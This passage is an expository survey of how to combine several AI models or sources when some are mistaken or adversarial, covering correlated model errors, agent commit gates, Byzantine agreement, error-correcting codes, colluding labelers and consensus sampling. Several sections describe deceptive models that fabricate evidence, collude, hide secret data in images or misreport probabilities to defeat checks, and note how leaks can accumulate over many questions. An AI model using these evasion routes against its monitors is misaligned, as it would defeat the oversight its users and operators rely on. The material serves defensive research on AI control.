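Multiple-choice questions show whether two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. If they do, the wrong votes go to one answer instead of being split among several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a collection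 of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar errors. It compared only models from different developers and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. The trend also matters when one model judges another's work.

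Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in ways that had less in common with other models' failures. One reason may be that the weaker models shared simple faults that the strongest avoided. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and 209 came from four models. Multiple-choice tests offer every model the same few wrong options, some of them plausible. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the overlap on these tests, because accurate models that all give the right answer would then appear to share an error. Accuracy is thus a poor guide to how much two models' errors overlap, and a receiver has to measure the overlap on its own kind of task.

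*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows how shared mistakes can affect a majority vote. It tested 15 models on a benchmark of 305 four-option legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

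Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true only in comparison with the best model. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and their vote scored almost ten points higher. With that average accuracy, a vote of 15 independent models would have reached about 98% and a vote of three about 84%, so the 15 votes were worth roughly three independent ones. Voting still helps someone who doesn't know which model is best, and finding the best one requires questions with known answers.

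At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group has the knowledge but no vote can extract it. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

### Different models or different data

Choosing models for their different errors can recover some of the lost value. Turkmen and colleagues show that if errors were independent, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that makes different mistakes may add more. Their method builds a panel by repeatedly adding the model whose answers contribute most to what the panel already provides. On medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, this worked better than picking the most accurate models. The method requires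 examples with known answers, since the receiver must first learn which errors the models share. MAKER discards overlong responses, which requires no such examples but works only because those responses are easy to recognise.

Even very different models will agree on a wrong answer if they all read the same wrong data. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (September 2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues published a benchmark that separates the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing data. An AI agent proposes an action on a computer system, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access rights. Two model calls check the proposal, and the action goes ahead only if both approve. The first check always reads a copy of the data from the same origin as the agent's. The second uses either the same model or a different one, and reads either the same copy or an independent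 source. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both checks approved.

| Second check | All unsafe proposals | Shared data out of date | All data out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same data | 74.2% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
| Different model, same data | 62.9% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Same model, independent data | 33.3% | 9.8% | 80.5% |
| Different model, independent data | 22.9% | 7.3% | 41.4% |

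Changing the data source helped far more than changing the model. If an administrator has withdrawn permission for an action but the shared copy still lists that permission, any model that reads the copy correctly will approve the action. An independent source will show the change unless that source is also out of date.

Most of the protection came from the independent data rather than from having two votes. When the first model checked only that data, it approved 37.3% of unsafe proposals. Also requiring approval from the check on the shared data lowered this only to 33.3%. Changing the model as well as the data lowered the figure to 22.9%, but the other model rejected many safe proposals. The share of tasks completed safely without human help fell from 45.3% to 27.5%.

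Zheng and colleagues recommend recording where each piece of data comes from and treating checks that share a source as one possible point of failure, even if different models run them. Checks can also fail together because they all happen too early. In a test on a real database, another program changed the data between the last check and the action. Every method that relied only on model checks then carried out the same 12 unsafe actions in 36 trials. A rule that the database enforced at the moment of writing prevented all 12, but this is possible only when the whole safety condition can be written exactly as a rule in the system receiving the action.

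The checking models were small (about four billion parameters each), and Zheng and colleagues created the faults artificially, so the percentages will not carry over to other systems. In a further test on financial questions, independent data gave no advantage because neither model was good enough at the task to benefit from it. One model rejected every answer, and the other approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one.

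## How many dishonest sources can a group tolerate?

The shared mistakes so far were honest. Suppose instead that up to f sources lie and coordinate their lies. The number of sources needed then depends on whether a receiver only has to collect their answers or the sources have to agree among themselves.

Suppose a receiver asks every source directly a question with one right answer, and up to f sources are dishonest. If honest sources always answer correctly, 2f + 1 sources are enough, because at least f + 1 give the right answer and at most f give the same wrong one. With only 2f sources, f dishonest ones can force a tie by all giving the same wrong answer.

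A group can tolerate fewer liars when its honest sources also make mistakes. Suppose seven sources vote on a yes-or-no question, and each honest one is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. One liar lowers the majority's accuracy from 99.7% to 98.4%, two lower it to 91.9%, and three lower it to 65.6%, because four honest sources can outvote three liars only when all four are right.

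### When the sources have to agree among themselves

Sometimes no single receiver counts the votes, and several processors must each act on a reading from the same sensor. A faulty sensor can send them different readings. Connecting all the processors to one wire does not solve this, because some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1. Lamport and colleagues describe the problem using a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

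With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 generals, counting the commander, to tolerate f traitors. The smallest impossible case is a group of three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, in which one of the three is a traitor.

Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack anyway, because the commander is loyal.

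Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, and so must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey a direct order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. One loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats.

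Further messages do not help if the traitor sticks to the same story. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often lead to false results in this field, and they cite a rigorous proof. They extend the result to larger groups by contradiction. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Asking only for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not reduce the number of generals needed.

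A fourth general makes the problem solvable. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each tells the other two what it received, and each then follows the majority of its three versions. If all three versions differ, the lieutenants follow a default such as retreating. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the loyal ones each have at least two true versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

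This takes nine messages. To cope with more traitors, the generals also relay what others relayed to them, so the number of messages grows quickly. The method's formula gives 156 messages for two traitors among seven generals and 3,609 for three among ten.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds requirement. Each lieutenant forwards the commander's signed order, so a traitor can no longer misreport what a loyal commander said. If a commander signs two different orders, both lieutenants see them, know that the commander is a traitor, and use the same default order. A version with more rounds of signing and forwarding works for any number of traitors.

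Processors can agree on a wrong value, so Lamport and colleagues recommend using several sensors as well as several processors. Signatures do not prevent this, since a dishonest source can sign a false answer. A receiver that cannot check the answers still needs a majority of the sources to be honest.

### Cheaper redundancy for stored data

Error-correcting codes protect data with less storage than keeping many copies. Suppose someone wants to store the numbers 2 and 3 on servers that may later return false values. The owner uses the numbers to define the line f(x) = 2 + 3x and gives each of four servers one value of f, at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. These values are 2, 5, 8 and 11. Later, the third server returns 9 instead of 8.

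The receiver looks for a line through at least three of the four points. The true line passes through the three honest ones. Any other line crosses the true line at most once, so it can pass through at most two points, one honest and one false. The receiver therefore recovers both numbers and learns which server gave a false value. Plain copying would need three copies of each number, or six values, for the same protection.

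This is a small Reed–Solomon code, a type of code that Sudan (2025), in *Algebra in Algorithmic Coding Theory*, explains in general form. The owner uses k numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most k − 1 and stores its values at n points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than k − 1 points, because their difference has at most k − 1 roots. The receiver can recover the data as long as no more than

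(n − k) / 2

of the values are false. To see why, suppose that two polynomials each differed from the received values at no more than (n − k)/2 points. They would differ from each other at no more than n − k points, and so agree at k or more, which is impossible.

Protection against f false values therefore costs 2f extra values, however much data there is. When k is 1, the polynomial is a constant, every server holds the same number, and the formula gives the 2f + 1 of majority voting. To protect 100 numbers against ten false values, a Reed–Solomon code stores 120 values. Plain copying stores 2,100, because the liars could direct all ten lies at copies of the same number. (Practical codes use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, which keeps the values from growing large.)

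No code can do this with fewer extra values. There are more possible messages than ways to fill k − 1 positions, so at least two messages must have encodings that match in the first k − 1 positions and differ only in the remaining n − k + 1. Someone who can change half of those remaining values can hide which of the two messages the owner stored.

With many servers, trying every possible set of dishonest ones would take far too long. Sudan describes fast algorithms that recover the polynomial without first searching for the false values.

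### Why lies cost more than accidents

With a fifth server added to the example, the true values are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. Two dishonest servers change 5 to 6 and 8 to 10. The true line passes through three of the reported points, but so does the line 2 + 4x, which matches the first three reported values, 2, 6 and 10. The receiver cannot tell which line is right.

The liars had to coordinate their two values to produce this tie. If two broken servers each return a random value out of a thousand possibilities, the chance that another line passes through three of the five points is at most about 0.3%. Five values therefore protect against one lie or, almost always, two random errors.

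The factor of two is general. *Bridging the Gap Between Shannon and Hamming* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2013) shows that, with the same redundancy, a code can correct about twice as many random errors as adversarial ones if its symbols can take enough different values. A receiver that plans only for random errors needs about half as many extra symbols, but liars can then mislead it.

A list decoder can recover some of this loss by returning every candidate that fits the received values well enough, instead of only one. In the tie above, the receiver knows that the answer is one of two lines. With well-designed codes, the list stays short even when the liars control almost as many values as random errors could spoil. The receiver then needs a little trustworthy information to choose from the list, such as the true value at x = 1 in the example.

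Unlike voting, codes require an honest party to encode the data before the liars handle it, so they suit storage and transmission better than new questions. Some calculations preserve the code. If every server doubles its value, the honest results are 4, 10, 16 and 22, which lie on the line 4 + 6x, so the receiver can still correct a lie. But if several AI models each write a legal opinion, no such formula links their answers.

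### Crowds in which most members lie

A short list of candidates and a little trusted information can also let a receiver get reliable results when most of its sources lie. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a manager who wants to pick the best items from a large collection, such as a set of student essays. Workers rate the items, but only a fraction α of the workers are reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave. The manager can personally rate a few items.

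The manager needs their own ratings when fewer than half of the workers are reliable. The liars can copy the reliable workers' exact pattern of high and low ratings but shuffle which items get which ratings. Both groups then look equally consistent, so the manager cannot tell from the workers' ratings alone which group to trust.

Reliable workers roughly agree with one another, so if they make up a fraction α of the crowd, they form a group of that size. There is room for at most 1/α separate groups that large. If a fifth of the workers are reliable, the manager has at most five such groups to compare with a few personal ratings.

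Two workers will rarely have rated the same items, so the manager cannot compare them directly. The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues instead estimates which items each worker would place at the top, and favours solutions in which many workers share the same list. Every worker's list has the same maximum length, so a spammer gains no extra influence by giving top marks to half the collection. The algorithm then scores each list against the manager's ratings and combines the best-scoring ones.

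Let β be the share of items that the manager wants to select and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. With at least 99% probability, the method succeeds if each worker rates a number of items proportional to

1 / (βα³ε⁴)

and the manager rates a number proportional to

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²).

When there are as many items as workers, neither number grows with the size of the crowd, so a manager with a million items does not need to personally rate more items than a manager with a hundred thousand.

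The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The reliable workers make independent errors.
- When the manager considers one item clearly better than another, the reliable workers do too, on average. They may be stricter or more lenient than the manager.
- The manager assigns items to workers at random, so the liars cannot choose what to rate.
- The manager sets a lower limit for α in advance, and rates items only after the workers have finished, so that the liars cannot adapt to those ratings.

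AI models that share misconceptions would break the assumption of independent errors. If α, β and ε are all 0.1, the formula also gives a workload of a hundred million ratings per worker, before any constant factor. Steinhardt and colleagues say this is probably more than necessary, whereas the manager's share is close to the minimum. Their theorem shows that an honest majority is not always necessary, but it does not give a practical method for small values of α. It also limits only the average loss, so a few very bad items can still get through.

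### Estimating reliability from agreement

A receiver without trusted ratings might try to work out which sources are reliable from how often they agree. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, can start by treating the majority answers as correct and counting how often each source matches them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the sources that matched more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

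Rating sources by how often they agree with one another works well when they err independently, because a careless source disagrees with the others more often than a careful one does. But colluding liars can agree with one another every time, so the method may rate them above honest sources that make occasional mistakes.

In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) measured this with four tools that inspect network traffic for cyberattacks. In each test, Zhang made some of the tools report the same wrong label, such as "harmless" for an attack. The table gives the share of traffic samples that each method classified correctly.

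| Corrupted tools (of 4) | Majority vote, same tools corrupted throughout | Dawid–Skene, same tools corrupted throughout | Dawid–Skene, different tools corrupted each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 100% | 87% |
| 2 | 31% | 45% | 84% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When one tool was corrupted throughout, Dawid–Skene identified it and ignored its votes. The majority vote did worse, probably because one of the other tools was weak even when it worked normally, which left many votes tied. When two tools were corrupted throughout, Dawid–Skene rated them as almost perfectly reliable, even though Zhang had given it starting estimates from a period when all four tools were uncorrupted. When the corrupted pair changed from sample to sample, no pair could gain a high reliability rating at the expense of the others, and accuracy was much higher.

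The mistaken ratings also spoiled later checks. Zhang took the two leading labels for each sample and tested them against the raw traffic data, which the corrupted tools could not alter. With two tools corrupted throughout, the two labels included the right one for only about 60% of the tested samples when they were chosen using Dawid–Skene weights, compared with 99.5% using equal weights. A receiver that has an independent check should therefore not use estimated reliability to choose which answers to check.

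The independent check compared each sample with labelled examples of known traffic. A fixed rule that combined this check with an equal-weight vote was always right with up to two corrupted tools. With three, it was right at least 80% of the time and otherwise abstained. But the check alone was right on every sample in every condition, so the tools did not improve accuracy in this test.

In a more realistic test, some of the labelled examples had wrong labels, which lowered the accuracy of the check alone to between 59% and 90%. Letting the check decide between the leading labels still worked best when two or three tools were corrupted. With one or none corrupted, counting the check as a fifth vote worked better, because the honest tools could then outvote its mistakes. The receiver would need to know roughly how many tools were corrupted to choose the better method.

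Zhang also gave the tools' reports to small language models and asked them for a verdict. With three corrupted tools and no independent check, no model was right more than 13% of the time. When the models adopted the false label, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed.

### Can language-model agents reach agreement?

Experiments on groups of language-model agents seem to disagree about how much harm a malicious member can do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that one malicious agent was enough to make consensus collapse. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of seven performed well with six malicious members, far beyond the one-third limit for Byzantine agreement.

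Berdoz and colleagues gave each honest agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. No number was better than any other. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposed number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Larger groups succeeded less often. Merely mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, most failed runs did not reach agreement in time, and the group rarely settled on an invalid number.

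A simple program would have solved the version without malicious agents in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The agents had no such rule and had to negotiate in free text. Their failure shows that these models did not work out a reliable procedure. It does not contradict the theory of Byzantine agreement, which assumes that loyal generals carry out a prescribed algorithm correctly. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two models from one family and one malicious strategy, with 25 runs for each combination of settings.

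The agents that Zheng and colleagues called malicious were copies of a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and were not trying to deceive anyone. They were instructed to be a helpful assistant, as was the "honest" agent, GPT-4o-mini. Each test used ten questions chosen because the stronger model did better on them.

Many of the supposedly malicious answers were right. In the mathematics test with all seven agents connected, 44 of the 70 answers (62.86%) were correct before any discussion. The honest agent can have supplied at most ten of these, so the six "malicious" agents must have given at least 34 correct answers out of 60. Discussion then raised the share of correct answers to 81.43%, but this did not require overcoming six agents that always answered wrongly.

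In a harder test, only one answer in seven was right at the start. The researchers added a classifier, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, that used each model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer was correct. Agents adopted the answers with the highest estimates, and when all seven were connected, every agent ended with the right answer to every question.

The success therefore came from recognising right answers. A receiver that can do this well enough needs only one source to supply the right answer, and the number of wrong answers hardly matters. The two results do not conflict, because the number game of Berdoz and colleagues had no right answer to recognise and so tested agreement, while this experiment mainly tested recognition. The one-third limit applies to guarantees that hold however the sources behave, so success against six weaker but non-adversarial models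 does not exceed it.

### Filtering what other agents say

A real liar could also interfere with the confidence estimates. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) retested the method of Zheng and colleagues with adversarial agents that gave wrong answers and always reported full confidence. In groups of seven with one such agent, the majority answer after discussion was right on only 35–43% of 100 mathematics problems. The four strongest agents had each been right about 80% of the time before the discussion, but during it they started copying the liar.

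Lee and colleagues propose that each agent should ignore its neighbours' stated confidence and score their answers itself. The agent then discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the designers expect any agent to have. If no agent has more than F, every remaining answer scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The network also needs enough connections for information to spread after each agent has discarded F messages.

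On the same mathematics problems, this kept the group's accuracy at 79–80%. The researchers also tested four copies of GPT-5.6-sol and three adversarial agents on harder competition problems. The GPT-5.6-sol copies solved every problem before discussion. After discussion, the group was right on 10% of the problems with the method of Zheng and colleagues and on 93.3% with the new filter.

A plain vote before the discussion would have scored 100%, because four right answers out of seven are a majority (the 2f + 1 rule with f = 3). The filter limited the harm that discussion did, but the group would have done better on these problems without discussion. Discussion was more useful to weaker agents. In a test on 500 mathematics problems with smaller models, filtering raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42–44% to 55–60%, while the strong agents gained about three percentage points.

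The guarantee concerns scores, so it is only as good as each agent's judgment of the answers. An overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. The adversarial agents in these tests took their wrong answers from a weaker model. Lee and colleagues did not test a more capable adversary, which could write wrong answers designed to score well.

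## Can several models be combined so that one bad model does little harm?

Voting can overrule a few bad models only if the good models' answers match, and two good models that each write a page of text will almost never produce identical text.

One way to combine models is to have a final model read all their answers and write a combined one. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tests how a single deceptive model affects such a system. Six models in two layers drafted answers, and a seventh wrote the final version. On 805 general questions, a judge model preferred the result to a reference model's answer 49.2% of the time, after adjusting for length. When one model was told to argue for the opposite conclusion and make up evidence, the figure fell to 37.9%, which eliminated the gain from combining models. In a reading test, the drafting models each saw part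 of a passage and the final model saw none of it. One deceptive model cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The paper's defences recovered most of the lost performance.

Another option is to have the models vote on each token as they generate text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies this to models trained on separate parts of a dataset that an attacker may have altered. Each altered example affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the winning token to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. A lead of 2k + 1 votes therefore withstands k altered examples. But one changed token alters the probabilities of all later tokens. The paper extends the guarantee to longer passages, though the tighter bound is slow to compute and the faster method may give a looser one.

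A final model that merges drafts also has to detect what is wrong with them, and some harmful content is hidden. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) gives the examples of working code with a hidden security hole and a picture of a cat that encodes a secret message. There are proofs that no inspection can reliably find such content.

Kalai's method compares the probabilities that different models assign to an answer instead of inspecting the answer itself. The receiver can calculate how likely a language model was to produce a text by running the model over it and multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, whereas a person can't say how likely they were to draw a particular picture of a cat. If one model would produce an answer often and another almost never, the receiver has a reason to distrust the answer, even if it looks perfect.

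### The minimum and the median

The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which aimed to stop a model from reciting works in its training data. The method splits the data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. A combined model then gives every answer the lower of the two models' probabilities. These add up to less than 1, so the method divides each by their sum, which is called the overlap of the two models. Suppose each model recites its own memorised text half the time, and otherwise the two behave identically. Each memorised text has probability zero under the other model, so the combined model never recites either.

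The division can undo the protection when the two models overlap very little. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas in a book. The model trained on the book always recites it, and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the same text. The lower of the two probabilities is one in a billion for the book and zero for everything else. Dividing by the total raises the book's probability to one, so the combined model recites it every time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that some training methods lead to this result.

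With three models, of which two are safe, the receiver could use the median instead of the minimum. If the safe models give an answer probabilities of one and two in a million, the median stays between those figures whatever the third model does. An average would let the third model raise the probability to about one in three. More generally, when most models are safe, the risk under the median is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by the overlap between those models. But the medians must also be divided by their total over all possible answers, which is infeasible to compute for long texts. There is no known efficient way to draw an answer from the resulting distribution.

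### How consensus sampling works

Consensus sampling, which Kalai developed with two cryptographers and presented in November 2025, avoids the division by allowing abstention. The receiver has n models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability of that answer under every one of the n models.
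3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all n.

If the receiver rejects the answer, it starts a new round. After R rejections it abstains.

The chance of drawing a particular answer in step 1 is the average of all n figures. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance in step 3 gives the probability that a round returns that answer, which is the average of the s lowest figures. A bad model can propose a particular answer more often, but the chance of accepting that answer falls to match.

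Suppose there are two models, s = 1, and an answer has probability 0.2 under one model and one in a million under the other. The receiver draws this answer in about 10% of rounds and accepts it about once in every 100,000 draws, so a round returns it with probability one in a million. If the second model had given it a probability of 0.1, a round would have returned it 10% of the time.

The risk bound holds because, for any answer, the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it average no more than the probabilities from any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe answers shows that a single round returns one of them with a probability no greater than the average risk of the s safest models. With at most R rounds, the total risk is at most R times that average. The argument works for any set of answers, so the receiver does not need to know which models are safe or which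 answers are unsafe.

### Risk and abstention

With two models and s = 1, the chance that a round returns anything equals the overlap. If the overlap is 0.3, the chance that ten rounds all return nothing is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

The actual risk is often well below the bound, because the process stops at the first accepted answer and seldom reaches the later rounds. If z is the chance that a round returns an answer, the risk is at most

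(1 − (1 − z)ᴿ) / z

times the average risk of the s safest models. This multiple never exceeds R or 1/z.

| Rounds (R) | Abstention, overlap 0.3 | Risk multiple, overlap 0.3 | Abstention, overlap 0.01 | Risk multiple, overlap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.0 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.8 | 95% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.2 | 90% | 9.6 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 3.3 | 82% | 18.2 |

Extra rounds add little risk and almost eliminate abstention when the models overlap well, but if they hardly overlap, the limit on rounds is what keeps the risk low. In the book example, ten rounds would return the recited text at most once in a hundred million attempts, and the receiver would get no answer the rest of the time. No other way of combining the same distributions can reduce abstention without raising the worst-case risk multiple.

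### One safe model or a safe majority

Setting s = 1 protects the receiver even if only one model is safe, but any bad model can then block every answer by giving probability zero to everything the safe model might write. Accepting only unanimous answers has the same weakness.

A safe majority removes this veto. Suppose two of three models are safe, s is 2, and the safe pair has an overlap of 0.2. The two lowest figures for any answer always include at least one from a safe model, so their average is at least half the lower of the two safe figures. Each round therefore has at least a 10% chance of returning an answer. The bad model can slow the process, but the chance of abstaining falls below 1% after 44 rounds.

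Overestimating s is dangerous. If s is set to 2 but two of the three models are bad, both bad models can give the same unsafe answer a probability of 1. The two lowest of the three probabilities then average about 0.5, and the first round returns the unsafe answer about half the time. The bound still holds, but it is useless because one of the "two safest models" is bad.

### Which harms and which models it suits

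Kalai points out that the method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause. A safe model has practically no chance of encoding a particular long secret by accident, so multiplying that chance by ten does not matter. But if users can trick even the better models into harmful answers 5% of the time, ten rounds raise the bound to 50%. Shared mistakes are a problem for the same reason. If every model tends to write the same insecure line of code, they all give it a high probability and the receiver accepts it. More varied models are less likely to share mistakes, but they also tend to overlap less, which leads to more abstentions.

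The reported probabilities also have to be correct. Suppose a bad model always proposes the same unsafe answer but reports its probability as one in a million, the same probability the safe model gives it. The two figures match, so step 3 accepts the answer every time. The receiver therefore has to run the models itself, or have someone it trusts run them, rather than rely on an untrusted provider's figures. Many commercial services also do not supply the full probabilities.

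Models that reason before answering create a further difficulty, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The answer's probability is the sum over all of them, which is usually far too much to calculate. Vyas and colleagues had this problem with image generators that work through a series of intermediate images. They applied their method to the whole series instead of the final image alone, which keeps the guarantee but makes the models look less alike.

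### Long answers and repeated questions

Even harmless models can have very little overlap on long answers. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of one collection of web text and measured how much their predictions for the next token overlapped. The loss of overlap averaged 0.508 bits per token for models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 bits for models with 350 million. A loss of 0.228 bits leaves an overlap of about 85%. If every token in a hundred-token answer had that loss, the overlap on the whole answer would be about one in seven million.

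That estimate is pessimistic. Two models with different punctuation habits may both continue in whichever style the text began, so the difference won't necessarily reduce overlap at every comma. The larger models also overlapped more than the smaller ones, but all of them were small models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how much today's models overlap.

If the overlap really were one in seven million, the receiver would need millions of rounds to get an answer, and the amount of computation would be the obstacle. The risk could still be acceptable for some harms. For example, a safe model has about one chance in 10²⁰ of encoding a particular 20-digit number by accident, and seven million times that is still less than one in a trillion.

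Short answers in a fixed form, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, are much more likely to overlap. The inventors also suggest designing the system to increase overlap, for instance by having large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final answer. The large models would then have less control over the wording, where a message could be hidden.

The guarantee covers only one question at a time, so an adversary can exploit it over many questions. Whatever the bad models do, the effect on the output is the same as choosing one of R answers drawn in advance from the safe models alone, or choosing none. This choice can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. A 20-digit number needs about 67 bits, so it could in principle leak over 20 questions.

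Cohen proves that the closely related guarantee for copyright has an extreme form of this weakness. A model can meet the guarantee on every prompt, however small the permitted leak per prompt, and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set by asking enough questions. A receiver who expects an adversary therefore has to limit the total number of questions as well as the rounds per question. Cohen built the model for the proof, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models leak this way.

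### Tests with images

The paper that introduced consensus sampling tested it on pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures, and a third produced normal-looking pictures that hid a made-up 20-digit card number. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's pictures. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one of these pictures, whereas choosing a source at random would have done so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

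This test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the third gave no probability to any picture but its own. For such sources, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the results are consistent with these rates, given that there were only 30 prompts. With so few prompts, a true failure rate of up to about 12% could also have produced no failures.

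Vyas and colleagues had earlier used models trained on different data. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard set of small images, so that the copies made up about 2% of the data. A model trained on the full set often reproduced the two pictures. They then discarded any output that this model was far more likely to produce than at least one of two other models, each trained on a separate half of the data that contained only one of the pictures. The filter removed only 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 remaining samples reproduced either picture. The unwanted outputs stood out clearly in this test, but an adversary that knew the threshold could try to stay below it.

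### Can the receiver avoid abstention?

Abstaining is a poor result for someone who needs a medical answer or a working program. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2026, first released in December 2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues propose Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it takes the s answers that came closest to acceptance (or all of them, if R is smaller than s). It then adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the models gave each of these answers and returns the one with the largest total.

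The new risk bound is the original bound plus a second term, the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback then returns an unsafe answer. Cui and colleagues call this term negligible because the chance of R failures shrinks exponentially as R grows. But that chance is the abstention rate of the original method, which was 72% in their main test and 83% when the bad models colluded. Most answers from the new method therefore came from the fallback, for which there is no useful bound. With R = 1, the method always returns the first answer drawn, which is no safer than picking a model at random.

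Cui and colleagues tested simulated groups of models. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of three Qwen models and altered those probabilities to simulate the bad models. They reported how often the final answer came from a safe model, counting abstentions as failures. The table separates abstentions from answers that came from bad models.

| Method and test | From a safe model | From a bad model | No answer |
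|---|---|---|---|
| Original, bad models in the minority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Reliable, bad models in the minority | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Original, bad models colluding | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Reliable, bad models colluding | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new version returned many more answers from safe models than the original method did, and about twice as many from bad ones. In the main test, 83% of its answers came from safe models, compared with 72% for the original. Under collusion, the figures were 68% and 9%. On these figures, the new version is better for a receiver that must have an answer to every question. The original is better if one bad answer could do great damage, and the receiver can send the questions it leaves unanswered to an expert or a trusted weaker model.

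The figures show which model supplied an answer, but not whether the answer was harmful. A bad model can supply a harmless answer that the safe models would also have given, and consensus sampling is designed to accept such an answer. The poor result under collusion therefore does not contradict the original guarantee, which is about the content of the answer. Neither these simulations nor the image tests show how often the method would abstain when given long answers from several different current language models.

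Cui and colleagues also propose learning from past failures. When someone finds that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops drawing from it on similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were bad. This could help with harms that eventually come to light, such as a security hole that an attacker exploits, but not with a secret message that nobody discovers.

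## When is an answer cheaper to check than to produce?

A receiver who combines several models still has to assume that some of them are safe. A receiver with a sound check that takes little work to run doesn't need that assumption, even if they have only one source and believe it is hostile.

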